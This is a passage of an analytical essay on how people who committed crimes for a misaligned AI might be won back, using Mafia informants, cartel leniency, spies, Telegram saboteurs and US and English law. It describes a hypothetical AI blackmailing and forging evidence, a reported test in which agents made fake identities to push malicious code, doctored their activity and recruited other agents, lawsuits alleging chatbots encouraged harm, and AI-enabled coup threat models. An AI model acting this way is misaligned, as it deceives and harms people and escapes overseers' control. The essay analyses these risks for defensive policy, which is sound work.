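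Acconcia and colleagues also note that Italian accomplices rarely cooperated before they were under investigation. Several of the most powerful bosses, including Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, never cooperated at all, despite multiple life sentences. They said they were protecting their status as men of honour, though they may also have feared for their families. Since Dana has not yet come under suspicion, the Italian record is little help in predicting whether she would come forward.

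People who gain by accusing others may accuse the innocent. In 1985 a court in Naples sentenced Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, to ten years in prison on the word of Camorra informants. An appeal court cleared him the following year. Paoli (2024) writes that the fight against the Mafia lost public support in the late 1990s, partly because prosecutors seemed to rely too heavily on such witnesses. A 2001 reform gave informants six months to reveal everything they knew about serious crimes. Vigna adds that they must declare their assets and stay away from other informants while preparing their statements, and that courts need other evidence to support what they say. An informant who lies can lose his protection and his reduced sentence.

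### Why cartel members race to confess

Firms that secretly fix prices can also escape punishment by giving evidence. Since 1993 the American government has promised immunity to the first member of a cartel that reports it and meets certain conditions, and dozens of countries have copied the policy. The second firm to come forward usually gets no more than a reduced fine.

Suppose two firms run a cartel. A conviction would cost each of them 10, the profits still to come are worth 4 to each, and the authorities have a 10% chance of finding the cartel without help. Let *q* be one firm's estimate of the chance that the other will confess first. If it keeps silent, its expected fine is 1 + 9*q* and its expected profit is 3.6(1 − *q*). If it confesses now, it pays nothing and earns nothing more from the cartel. Confessing is therefore better when

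1 + 9*q* > 3.6(1 − *q*)

which is true once *q* exceeds about 0.21. Firms that trust each other will keep quiet, but a one-in-four suspicion is enough to send one of them to the authorities, and each knows that the other is making the same calculation. If immunity stayed open to everybody, a firm could safely wait, because it could still confess after its partner did. Its expected fine would then be no more than 1, against profits of 3.6, and neither firm would move.

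The auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's colluded on the commissions they charged sellers. Christie's went to the American authorities first and received immunity. Sotheby's paid a $45 million fine, and its former chairman, Alfred Taubman, went to prison. Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the American policy of granting leniency to cartel members who confess had raised the cartel detection rate by about 62% and cut the formation rate by about 59%. Both figures depend on a model because nobody can count undetected cartels.

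A firm in a cartel knows its partners and has reason to fear them. The same is true of Mafia soldiers, but they may also kill an informant, which price-fixers rarely do. Dana has never met another ally, so she has no reason to hurry to confess first unless an investigator can convince her that another ally exists. Even then, if only the first ally to confess could get immunity, the rest would have another reason to stay loyal once someone had claimed it.

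### A way out for spies

Spies who betray their own agencies often work alone and, like Dana, may go undetected for years. David Charney, an American psychiatrist who has treated intelligence officers and interviewed several convicted spies, thinks many of them want to stop but see no safe way to do it. According to Fox News' *The Foxhole*, he believes they begin in personal crisis, feeling as if they are drowning, and then find that serving a foreign government has only made things worse.

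Charney proposes a National Office of Intelligence Reconciliation, where such people could turn themselves in. *The Challenges and a New Solution*, a page on his website NOIR4USA, limits the offer to spies whom nobody has yet identified. His white paper setting out the plan, *NOIR*, says the office should be small, cheap, publicly known and independent of the intelligence agencies. Its independence matters because a spy is unlikely to confess to the colleagues he has betrayed.

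Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent and one of the spies Charney interviewed, shows why stopping alone may not be enough. In 1980 his wife caught him with papers connected with his work for the Soviet Union. He told her he had given the Russians nothing of value, promised to stop, and, on a priest's advice, agreed to give the money to charity. He stopped for about five years, then offered his services to the KGB and spied on and off until his arrest in 2001. If he could have confessed safely in 1980, the FBI might have learned what he had already given away and permanently cut off his access to secrets.

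Hanssen also illustrates the case against the plan. One of the first secrets he sold was the name of a Soviet general who was working for the Americans, and Moscow later executed the general. Many people would find it intolerable for Hanssen to escape a long sentence after that. The offer might also tempt people to start spying if they thought they could sell secrets for a few years and then turn themselves in. Limiting it to unidentified spies reduces this temptation, because a spy never knows how close the investigators are and could lose his chance at any moment. Some temptation remains, since a careful spy may be confident that nobody suspects him. A foreign service could also send a spy who only pretends to repent, to learn what the Americans know or to mislead them.

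No country is known to have tried the plan, so there is no evidence on how many spies would come forward. Some would suspect a trap, and an independent office could reassure them only if the law required prosecutors to honor its promises. Even then, a spy would have to identify himself before he could be sure of the terms.

Cartel authorities have partly solved this last problem. In some countries a firm's lawyer can ask, without naming the firm, whether immunity is still available. The lawyer can then reserve the firm's place in the queue, known as a marker, while the firm gathers evidence. A similar arrangement would let a spy, or someone in Dana's position, find out what the authorities were offering before she had to admit what she had done.

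## What changes when the leader is an AI

Keith Raniere and Totò Riina could watch only so many followers at once, and the police eventually arrested both. An AI could watch all its allies at once, and nobody could imprison it. But some of these advantages also make its threats and promises harder to believe, so not all of them help it keep Dana.

### A complete record

An AI can keep every message Dana ever sent it, whereas human leaders forget things, lose papers and misremember who did what. This strengthens her fear of leaving, since the AI could use even old or minor acts against her. The record may also affect how she sees herself. If she told herself in month 10 that she had never really agreed to any of this, the AI could show her the message in which she agreed.

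In Schelling's story, the kidnapper and his victim could each send the other to prison. Dana has no such hold over the AI, because it cannot go to prison. Her evidence might lead its developers to shut it down, but copies of it might survive. The AI can therefore threaten to expose her more freely than a gang boss could.

The record could also help her leave. If the messages show that the AI hid what it was or threatened her, they may be her best defence, as the NXIVM collateral became evidence that the women had acted under pressure. She would be wise to keep her own copies, because the AI could alter the ones it holds.

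### Evidence it could make up

An AI can also invent evidence. It could fake a recording of Dana's voice as a new threat against her, or a letter from a prosecutor to persuade her that she couldn't get a deal. It could also fake an engineer's report that blamed the technician for his own death, so that she would feel less guilty about her signature.

An AI could even use forged evidence to bind someone who had done nothing wrong. This would be an ordinary threat rather than a hold based on the person's own complicity, so refusing the AI's early requests would not protect them.

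But forgery also makes real evidence less convincing. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that once people know how easy it is to fake a recording, guilty people can dismiss genuine ones as fakes. To see how much this might help Dana, recall that she leaves if

(1 − p)(S − L) > p(V + D) + K

Here *p* is the AI's chance of winning as she sees it. S and L are her punishments for staying and for leaving if it loses, and V and D are what she would gain by staying and lose by leaving if it wins. K is the harm from the evidence it would release if she left. Suppose K was 6, but half the people who matter to her would dismiss the evidence as fake, so K falls to 3. With the earlier figures (S at 20, L at 5, V at 0 and D at 30), she would then leave when *p* was below about 0.27 instead of 0.2. But she can't count on that much doubt, because the false report carries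 her signature and the data centre has its own copy.

### A private conversation every day

An AI could talk in private with each of a thousand followers for an hour a day, which no human leader could do. Whenever Dana began to doubt her excuses, the AI could offer her a new one, so daily contact should strengthen the beliefs that keep her loyal.

AI systems seem to be good at this kind of conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. Relative to a chat about an unpolitical topic, AI raised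 agreement by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters (four of them world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for members of the public.

The debaters did not do significantly better after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. Its advantage probably came from how many factual claims it could fit in, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were very bad at noticing which partners had made things up.

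The AI would badly outpace a friend who tried to argue Dana out of its project by text message. But the human persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend may have influence that a stranger lacks.

The fourth experiment measured what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Participants also rated the AI higher than the fundraisers on questions about escalating commitment, but they rated it higher on all fourteen questions, so they may simply have felt more convinced.

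Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

If Dana's beliefs fade in the same way, the AI has to keep talking to her to keep her convinced, and a few months without contact might do more than any argument to change her mind. This is far from certain, because the experiments did not test daily conversations, which might have a more lasting effect. Dana also has her own motive to go on believing, unlike someone with a mild opinion about British policy, and losing contact with the AI would not make her less afraid of prison.

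The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death alleges much more intense private influence. According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, the family's complaint says that Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans, and that within days the exchanges resembled a romance. The complaint also alleges that Gemini persuaded him that his father was a spy, according to Mondo's Bosnian news report *Gemini mu davao jezive zadatke, pa ga nagovorio da se ubije*. The two men worked together in the family business, so the father might have been well placed to help.

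Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes a father describing his son as a "vulnerable user" who became an "armed operative in an imagined war". Google has defended its safeguards, and no court seems to have ruled on the suit as of early October 2026.

Even if every allegation is true, the case does not show that Gavalas was bound by what he had already done for Gemini. He gave up his mission near Miami airport after waiting too long for the truck, and the complaint attributes what followed to the conversations, not to his earlier actions. It also blames Google's design choices, such as encouraging emotional dependence, and its argument does not depend on the chatbot having aims of its own. O'Brien mentions another suit in which a chatbot allegedly came between relatives. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, claim that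 ChatGPT deepened her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her at home. O'Brien's account of that suit mentions no missions.

### Comrades Dana has never met

An AI that keeps its helpers apart can't rely on their loyalty to one another. Dana, for example, would not have to give a friend's name to the police.

But isolation also hides other people's departures from Dana. If half of the AI's allies quit next week, she would keep getting the same confident messages, and her estimate of its chances might not change.

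The AI could also invent comrades for its human ally. An agent did something similar to a stranger in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

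In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

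AISI urges caution in interpreting this. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the whole situation was fictional.

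The test does show that a current model can produce a small crowd of false supporters without being asked. It gives little evidence of how hard an ally would find it to refuse, because the maintainer had never done anything for the agent. He could reject the code without admitting to an earlier mistake, and the agent had no secret to reveal. Dana would have to admit to a mistake, and her AI does have a secret it could reveal. If three invented colleagues told her that they had signed reports like hers and slept well, she might find them more convincing than the AI speaking for itself. She would also be more shaken if she found out that none of them existed.

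### Saboteurs hired by text message

The closest human equivalent of Dana's contact is a Russian intelligence officer on Telegram. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says such officers recruit Ukrainians online and pay them for arson and bombings without ever meeting them. Firstpost's *Is Russia paying Ukrainians to become suicide bombers via Telegram?* (2025) reports more than 700 arrests since January 2024, with minors making up nearly a quarter of those held. Most of this information comes from the SBU, which is fighting the recruiters, and from people it has caught, so it seldom includes recruits who did one job and then stopped answering.

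Recruiters do the same in the rest of Europe. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, records 41 further incidents, bringing the centre's total since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine to 151, with 172 identified perpetrators, according to The Insider. Research by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, found that money was a key motive and that payments ranged from hundreds to thousands of euros, according to Fosse 107, a British radio station. Some of the recruits may not have known whom they were working for.

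The tasks often become more serious. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, describes seven teenagers whose first job was to spray provocative graffiti. They went on to burn railway equipment and then received orders to build a bomb, but the SBU stopped them before they had assembled it. Security Outlines' *The Digital Frontline* describes a 17-year-old who posted online that he wanted remote work and heard from a recruiter in less than half an hour. His first task was to set fire to a conscription office's van, and a later one was to plant a bomb in another.

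UNITED24 Media calls these first jobs a test of the teenagers' willingness, so the recruiters may only have been picking out those who were already willing, even though the pattern looks like foot-in-the-door.

Recruiters who start by offering money can later turn to threats. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, described chat groups that first offer children small paid tasks and then turn to intimidation, blackmail and beatings. When children refuse, the organisers threaten them with weapons and say they will send compromising material about them to the SBU, Ukraine's security service. The youngest recruit was 11. The account says the children got involved for money, not ideology, so fear may be the main thing keeping them involved.

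The recruiter risks very little by making such a threat, because a teenager who has only seen a username can't name anybody, and the officer behind it is in Russia. An AI would be in much the same position with Dana, who knows its requests in detail but may not know where it runs or who else works for it.

Some recruits don't know what they are doing. New Lines Magazine describes a 42-year-old mother whose contact told her she was delivering a large sum of money. The package was a bomb, which teenagers aged 14 to 17 had built on instructions from their handlers. It killed her and several soldiers from a demining unit. As in the plot Krook imagined, each person knew only part of the plan.

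The handlers have killed recruits who knew more. UNITED24 Media reports that in March 2025, two teenagers in Ivano-Frankivsk were carrying a bomb to where they were supposed to leave it when the handlers, who were tracking them by GPS, set it off in their bag. One died, and the SBU prepared to charge the other, a 15-year-old, with complicity in a terrorist act. The BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* describes a boy it calls Vlad, who travelled 500 miles to plant a bomb for a promised $2,000. His handler told him to film the scene with a phone so the handler could detonate the bomb when somebody got into a van. Vlad told the BBC he thought it might go off while he was connecting the wires.

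A recruiter who has no personal tie to his recruits, and can find more within half an hour, loses little by sacrificing one and also gets rid of a witness. An AI could be in the same position. A recruit who understood this would have a strong reason to leave. News of such deaths may therefore weaken the hold of the recruiter's threats, because obeying him is dangerous too.

Ukraine has tried to make it easier for people to come forward. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU calls on Ukrainians to report attempts of recruitment for arson* announced a Telegram chatbot that lets people report an approach in a few clicks. The chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). Evidently many people approached by a recruiter do not go along with him.

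Article 111 of Ukraine's criminal code also offers some relief. It exempts citizens from punishment for treason if they have done nothing to carry out the assignment and voluntarily tell the authorities about it. It doesn't cover a boy who has already burned a railway cabinet, though he needs it more. A Ukrainian court can count a confession in his favour, but he has no guarantee, so his recruiter's threat to expose him becomes serious just as he loses the exemption. Dana would have passed that point by month 3 at the latest, when she took the money. A law that also covered people who had completed a minor task and reported it before anyone got hurt would reach recruits while the threats were still new.

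The parallel with Dana is imperfect because many of these recruits are children, they live in a country at war, and most of those whose stories reach the press served for weeks rather than most of a year. But their cases show that a stranger who sends text messages and money can get people to commit serious crimes even when they do not love him, believe in him or know his name. Nobody has measured whether the first crime made these recruits less likely to stop.

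### Promises that no court enforces

Suppose the AI has promised Dana a comfortable life if it wins. She cannot sue it if it breaks its word. Criminals can't sue each other either, but a boss who cheats his men soon has trouble finding others, because they talk. If the AI's allies have never met, they cannot warn one another, so word of a broken promise would hardly spread. Promises of future reward are therefore a weak way to keep Dana loyal. The AI could pay her in advance instead, but money she already has gives her no reason to stay.

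Its threats have a similar weakness. A threat works only if obeying it brings safety, and Dana can't check that the AI has deleted anything, because a program can easily copy a file. If she thinks the AI will eventually expose her whether she stays or leaves, she expects to suffer the harm K either way, so K, like a sunk cost, gives her no reason to stay.

A prosecutor has an advantage over the AI because he can put his offer in writing, Dana's lawyer can read it, and a judge can usually hold him to it. Someone trying to reach her could ask what she would do if the AI or the prosecutor broke a promise, since she has a remedy only against the prosecutor. The argument fails if she thinks courts won't exist after the AI wins, so she also has to believe that the AI can lose.

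### When machines can do the work

In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power that his subjects give him. Anyone seizing a country has needed people to arrest opponents, guard buildings and run offices, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow and expected special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The commanders held back, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson and two colleagues warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup requires. They were mostly concerned with human leaders, but a misaligned AI that could replace soldiers and officials would not need their consent either.

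Experiments suggest that machines refuse dishonest instructions less often than people do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate tasks in which cheating paid, such as reporting the roll of a die, to a machine or another person. Machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though people did not always ask machines for more cheating than they asked of humans. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not end it.

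People were also more willing to cheat when they handed work to machines. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the same study, found that requests for cheating rose when people could get dishonest results without spelling them out, for example by setting the machine a general goal, whether or not they had a choice about delegating. In month 6 Dana might have found it easier to tell a program to get the report through the audit than to write a false line herself. She would then have had less of a lie to justify, so the act might have bound her less, but she would also have been more likely to do it. These experiments involved small sums, and a human gave the orders in all of them, so they can't show how people behave when an AI gives the orders.

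An AI may also find helpers among other AIs. During the July 2026 test, AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used those accounts.

For Dana, all this affects V, the value to her of being on the winning side. An AI that still needs managers to sign reports has a reason to keep her safe and reasonably content. Once machines can do her job, that reason disappears, but she is still a witness. Suppose she comes to expect the AI to discard her, so that V falls from 0 to −20. With the other figures unchanged and no evidence to release, she would leave when *p* was below 0.6 instead of one third. If she thought the AI would treat loyal allies and deserters equally badly, V + D would be zero, and she would leave unless the AI was certain to win.

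The AI might be generous. Looking after a few hundred former helpers would take almost none of a very powerful system's resources, and its aims might even include their welfare. But Dana has no way to check this, and by the time she found out, it would be too late to do anything about it. A rebel commander who has won still needs soldiers and supporters, so his old comrades keep some power over him, but Dana would have no power over the AI.

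The argument is most likely to move allies who stay out of fear or for money. It would do little to sway people who have fused with the AI or its cause, because they may want it to win even if they gain nothing or die. It might also frighten some allies into working harder, in the hope of being among the last the AI discards.

Dana's information is most useful to a prosecutor while the AI still relies on people, because the prosecutor could use it to find and stop others who are helping the AI. Her refusal to sign another report would also hinder the AI now. Once software can write and file the reports unaided, her refusal would no longer hinder it, though she could still tell investigators what happened in month 6.

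## Could people who committed crimes for an AI be won back?

Dana has far more to confess in month 10 than she had in month 1. Much guiltier people have changed sides, but they were leaving human leaders. A pessimist can argue that an AI's allies are beyond reach because their crimes bind them to it, those bonds outlast contact with the AI, no offer that the public would accept outweighs the bonds, and no ally would believe such an offer in time. If all four premises are true of someone, nobody can win her back while it would still help.

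### The four premises

There are good reasons to doubt the first premise. Most of the people whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted escaped, including some it had forced to kill, and people committed to a cause are more likely both to commit crimes for it and to stay with it. But the pessimist can drop the psychological claim and still argue that fear of exposure would hold Dana, even if signing the report had changed none of her beliefs. If she says nothing, investigators may never trace the report to her, whereas if she confesses they will certainly know. Disproving the premise would not prove the optimist right either. The loyalty of an ally who has believed in the AI from the start doesn't depend on her crimes, and she may be the hardest of all to win back.

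Cutting Dana off from the AI and waiting might change her mind, because the people whom an AI persuaded in Hackenburg's experiments had lost most of their new opinions within five to ten months. But separation does much less about the reasons her crime gives her to stay on the AI's side. The people in the experiments had no reason to cling to a view about British policy, while Dana has to explain a technician's death to herself. A prosecutor can also charge her years after her last message to the AI.

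The third premise is most plausible for undetected allies, who are the people the state most needs to hear from. An ally whom nobody suspects gains little from a discount on a sentence she doesn't expect to serve. The worst crimes support the premise less clearly. The public will accept less leniency for them just when the ally needs more, but a heavy sentence also gives the state more to bargain with. Cutting a sentence of 20 units by 60% spares the ally 12, while the same cut to a sentence of 8 spares her fewer than 5. Lauren Salzman, who testified against Keith Raniere after her own arrest, stood to gain a lot in this way.

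Prosecutors can move quickly when they have prepared. McDermott's *SDNY to become haven for corporate declinations through new voluntary self-disclosure program* reports that in February 2026 the federal prosecutors in Manhattan (SDNY) told companies they could get a conditional promise of no prosecution within two to three weeks if they reported their own financial crimes. A pessimist will answer that companies have lawyers on call, and that an AI could forge a prosecutor's letter and send Dana its next request tomorrow. The fourth premise is probably true today, but largely because nobody has prepared an offer for people like her, and a government could prepare one more easily than it could change anyone's conscience.

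### Dana's decision in month 10

Let T be the harm Dana expects from the AI's retaliation before anyone knows whether it will win, whether it releases her messages or pays someone to hurt her. Adding T to the condition for leaving gives:

(1 − p)(S − L) > p(V + D) + T

As before, *p* is her estimate of the AI's chance of winning. If the AI loses, her punishment is S if she stayed and L if she left. If it wins, she gains V by staying or loses D by leaving. Suppose a prosecutor has promised her immunity, so that L is only the anger of people she knows, and set S at 20, L at 5, V at 0, D at 30 and T at 3. She then leaves if 15(1 − *p*) > 30*p* + 3, which is true when *p* is below about 0.27.

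| Dana's situation | She leaves when *p* is below |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 0.27 |
| No immunity, so L is 17 | never |
| An even chance that the prosecutor keeps the promise, so L is 11 | 0.15 |
| Reliable protection from retaliation, so T is 0 | 0.33 |
| She expects the AI to treat her badly even if she stays, so V is −15 | 0.40 |
| She expects the AI to discard her, so V is −30 | 0.80 |
| She expects the AI to discard her, and T is 0 | 1 |

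In the last row, any leniency at all is enough unless she is certain that the AI will win. If it wins, she is 30 worse off whether she stayed or left, so her decision depends only on what happens if it loses. In that case, she does better by leaving as long as L is smaller than S.

The result is fragile. If T were 1 instead of 0 and she put the AI's chances at 95%, leaving would have to spare her more than the 20 units of punishment she faces, which is impossible. The result also depends entirely on what she believes. An AI that intends to discard her will keep her loyalty if she thinks it will look after her, because she then sets V at 0 or higher. She might also abandon an AI that would have kept its word, if she didn't trust it.

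An investigator can truthfully tell her that she has no way to hold the AI to a promise. Nobody knows whether the AI will get rid of her, so telling her that it certainly will would be an exaggeration. If she noticed, she might stop trusting the offer of immunity too, which would raise L.

All these figures leave out the technicians. If Dana thinks leaving would prevent another death, and values that at 5 whoever wins, the left side grows by 5 and she leaves when *p* is below about 0.38. In this example, concern for the next victim raises that threshold more than a bodyguard would.

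### What American law offers her

Dana would have to rely on ordinary criminal law, which lawmakers wrote with human ringleaders in mind. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue AI agents. If no court can convict the software and its developer escapes blame, Dana is the easiest one to prosecute, because her name is on the report.

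In return for her help, an American prosecutor can agree not to charge her, or can let her plead guilty to a lesser offence and ask the judge for a shorter sentence. A court can also order her to testify with immunity. Prosecutors then cannot use her testimony, or anything they learn from it, against her, but they may still charge her based on other evidence. A promise from one federal office usually doesn't bind every other prosecutor. State law ordinarily governs a death at work, so a state prosecutor could still charge her over the technician's death.

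In April 2024 the Justice Department made something closer to a standing offer. Argentieri, the head of its Criminal Division, set out the terms in *Criminal Division’s Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals*. People who had taken part in certain business crimes would escape prosecution if they reported the crimes before the department knew of them, told it everything, helped to convict others at least as guilty as themselves, gave up their profits and compensated the victims. Chief executives, public officials and the organisers of a scheme could not apply. The department has since archived the announcement, so a lawyer would have to check whether the offer still stands.

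Dana would probably have failed to qualify even in 2024. The programme covered fraud, money laundering and bribery. That might have included the money she took in month 3, if it came through a company, but not a false safety report. She also had to come forward before any government investigation had begun, and an inquiry into the technician's death would rule that out. Finally, she had to act before any threat of imminent disclosure to the government or the public. Read literally, this condition would let a blackmailer disqualify his victim by threatening to expose her.

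Ignoring the AI's messages would not be enough to withdraw from the conspiracy either. Calvin Smith belonged to a gang that sold drugs in Washington for about a decade. He spent the last six years of the conspiracy in prison, and argued that prosecutors had therefore missed the five-year deadline for charging him. The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in 2013. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a conspirator who merely becomes inactive is still a member. He has to do something to disavow or defeat the plan, and prove that he did. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, withdrawing ends his liability for what his confederates do afterwards, but it is a complete defence only if the deadline for prosecution, counted from his withdrawal, had passed before he was charged.

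The trial judge in Smith's case told the jury that a conspirator must communicate his withdrawal in a way likely to reach the others. For Dana, that could mean warning the AI before she goes to the police. American courts have generally accepted a full confession to the authorities instead, which is much safer. She may not have been in a conspiracy, since that requires an agreement between people and she has dealt only with software. But if another of the AI's human allies was in on the plan, a prosecutor might argue that the two had a common purpose. Either way, withdrawing now would not excuse what she signed in month 6.

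### What English law offers her

English prosecutors have had a clear statutory power to grant immunity since 2005. Under section 71 of the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*, certain prosecutors can give a person a written immunity notice, which prevents proceedings for the offences it describes except in circumstances set out in the notice. The notice applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It would not bind a Scottish or American prosecutor, which could matter if the AI ran on servers in Virginia. The power originally covered any offence, but was later limited to offences serious enough for a Crown Court trial, which would almost certainly include a false report that led to a death.

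Prosecutors rarely grant immunity. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Assistance provided by Offenders* treats it as exceptional, along with a promise not to use what someone reveals to prosecute her. Most offenders who help receive a shorter sentence, and a court can also review a sentence if the offender decides to help later. Guildhall Chambers' *The Price of Justice* (2024) reports that Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, wanted to pay offenders who assist investigations, as some American schemes do.

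A promise not to use what Dana says against her might suit her first conversation with the police. She could describe the contact, the payments and the other requests without incriminating herself. The promise would not protect her from evidence that detectives found on their own, such as the copy of the report that the data centre already has.

### Duress and whistleblowing

People who act under threat can sometimes plead duress. In both countries the threat normally has to be of death or serious injury, and the person must have had no reasonable way to escape it. Threatening to expose a secret is not enough. English courts also refuse the defence to people who chose to associate with criminals when they should have expected pressure. A court might find that Dana made that choice in month 5, when she learned who was writing to her and carried on.

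Duress is no defence to murder in England or in most American states. In 1987 the House of Lords, then England's highest court, refused it to two young men who said they had helped to kill because an older man would otherwise have killed them. Dana did not mean to hurt anyone, so she would more likely be charged with manslaughter. Duress is still a defence to that in England, but the AI has not threatened her life. The murder rule matters more to an ally who is forced to kill, for instance by a thug the AI has hired to hold her at gunpoint. Under that rule she would have no legal excuse, although her moral excuse might be strong.

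Whistleblower laws mostly protect jobs. American law forbids employers from punishing workers who complain about unsafe conditions, though a worker has only 30 days to report retaliation to the federal safety agency. British law protects workers who reveal crimes or dangers to health and safety. Neither law prevents a prosecutor from charging the person who speaks up, and Dana's employer could say it dismissed her for signing the false report and not for revealing it.

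American reward schemes have often had the same gap. Mondaq's *DOJ Dangles More Carrots for Individual Informants with New Pilot Program* says that a Justice Department plan to pay informants covered only people who had taken no part in the crime, so the department needed a separate programme for participants. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some of the developers' employees, but probably not a manager at another company's data centre.

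### The deceived, the paid, the blackmailed and the convinced

Dana's reasons for helping the AI have changed over time. It deceived her in month 1 and paid her in month 3. By month 10 it may be blackmailing her, and she may half believe in its project. The same offer would not suit her at every stage.

A deceived ally should be the easiest to win back, since the truth alone may be enough to make her stop. Krook illustrates the English rule on innocent agents with the case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child without knowing it was poisoned, and the child died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder. Once a lawyer explains the rule to her, an ally deceived in this way can usually cooperate at little legal risk. She also never adopted a cause she would have to renounce.

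People who suspected something and chose not to ask face more legal risk, because a court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Krook would go further and hold hired helpers liable for commonly known risks even if they intended no crime. Such a rule might make people warier of strange errands, but it would also give a helper who discovers the truth a reason to hide it, unless the law exempted those who reported what they had done.

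Paid allies will often stop when the payments do, or when the work becomes too dangerous for the price. They too will decide whether to cooperate based on the terms they are offered, but someone who signed documents for money may also lie to an investigator for a good deal. She should have to give up the money, as the 2024 American programme required, and other evidence should support whatever she says. Asking her to repudiate the AI's cause would be largely pointless if she never cared about it. It is harder to keep her from accepting the next offer, and for that she may need a legal income and fewer debts.

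For someone under blackmail, the degrees of return come in a different order. She may have repudiated the cause months ago, or never have accepted it, but she can't stop while the AI can use its evidence against her. Cooperation may have to come first, because telling a prosecutor what the AI knows about her removes most of the threat and frees her to refuse its requests. A promise of leniency does little for her if she is also hiding something shameful but legal, such as an affair. She may need help telling her family before she can talk to the police.

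The convinced ally is the hardest to win back, because more leniency may only offend her and giving evidence would harm something she loves. An investigator could instead ask her only to stop signing reports, which would spare the technicians without requiring her to betray anyone. Italy once took a similar approach, rewarding imprisoned terrorists who gave up violence but refused to inform. She might cooperate later if her faith in the AI weakened. Repudiating the AI matters more for her than for the others, because otherwise she may go back to it as soon as it asks. A promise of mercy can't make her repudiate it, but it can make leaving easier if she changes her mind.

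### While it needs her, after it loses, and after it wins

Dana is most valuable while the AI still needs people. She can refuse to sign the next report and show investigators how the contact approached her, which may lead them to others. The AI has not yet won or lost, so an offer can affect what she does. On the first set of figures, she would accept immunity if she thought the AI had a one in five chance of winning, but refuse it at one in three.

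Once the AI has lost, *p* is zero and the condition shrinks to S − L > T. The threat of retaliation may have ended as well, but she could still be caught. At the earlier 30% chance of being traced, her expected loss from keeping quiet is 6, so immunity is barely worth accepting because it still leaves her with an L of 5. If investigators seize the AI's records and the chance rises to 90%, her expected loss from silence rises to 18, which gives her a strong reason to talk, though by then the investigators need her less.

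Even after the AI is defeated, its opponents may still need help from its human allies. Equipment that an ally certified as safe may still be running, and an ally may know where a surviving copy of the AI is. Allies who were paid or blackmailed should be fairly easy to win back, since nobody is paying or threatening them any more. Those who believed in the AI's cause may give up hope after its defeat, or they may hide the copy.

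Offering immunity after the AI's defeat can undermine an offer made before it. If Dana expects the same immunity to be available later, she risks a punishment of 5 whether she stays or leaves, instead of 20 for staying, so she has no reason to leave early and face retaliation. People who come forward while the outcome is uncertain therefore need clearly better terms than those who wait. Once a government has won and is looking for hidden copies of the AI, it will want to give latecomers the same terms, and allies can foresee that. A deadline set by statute would be harder to relax, though parliaments can change statutes.

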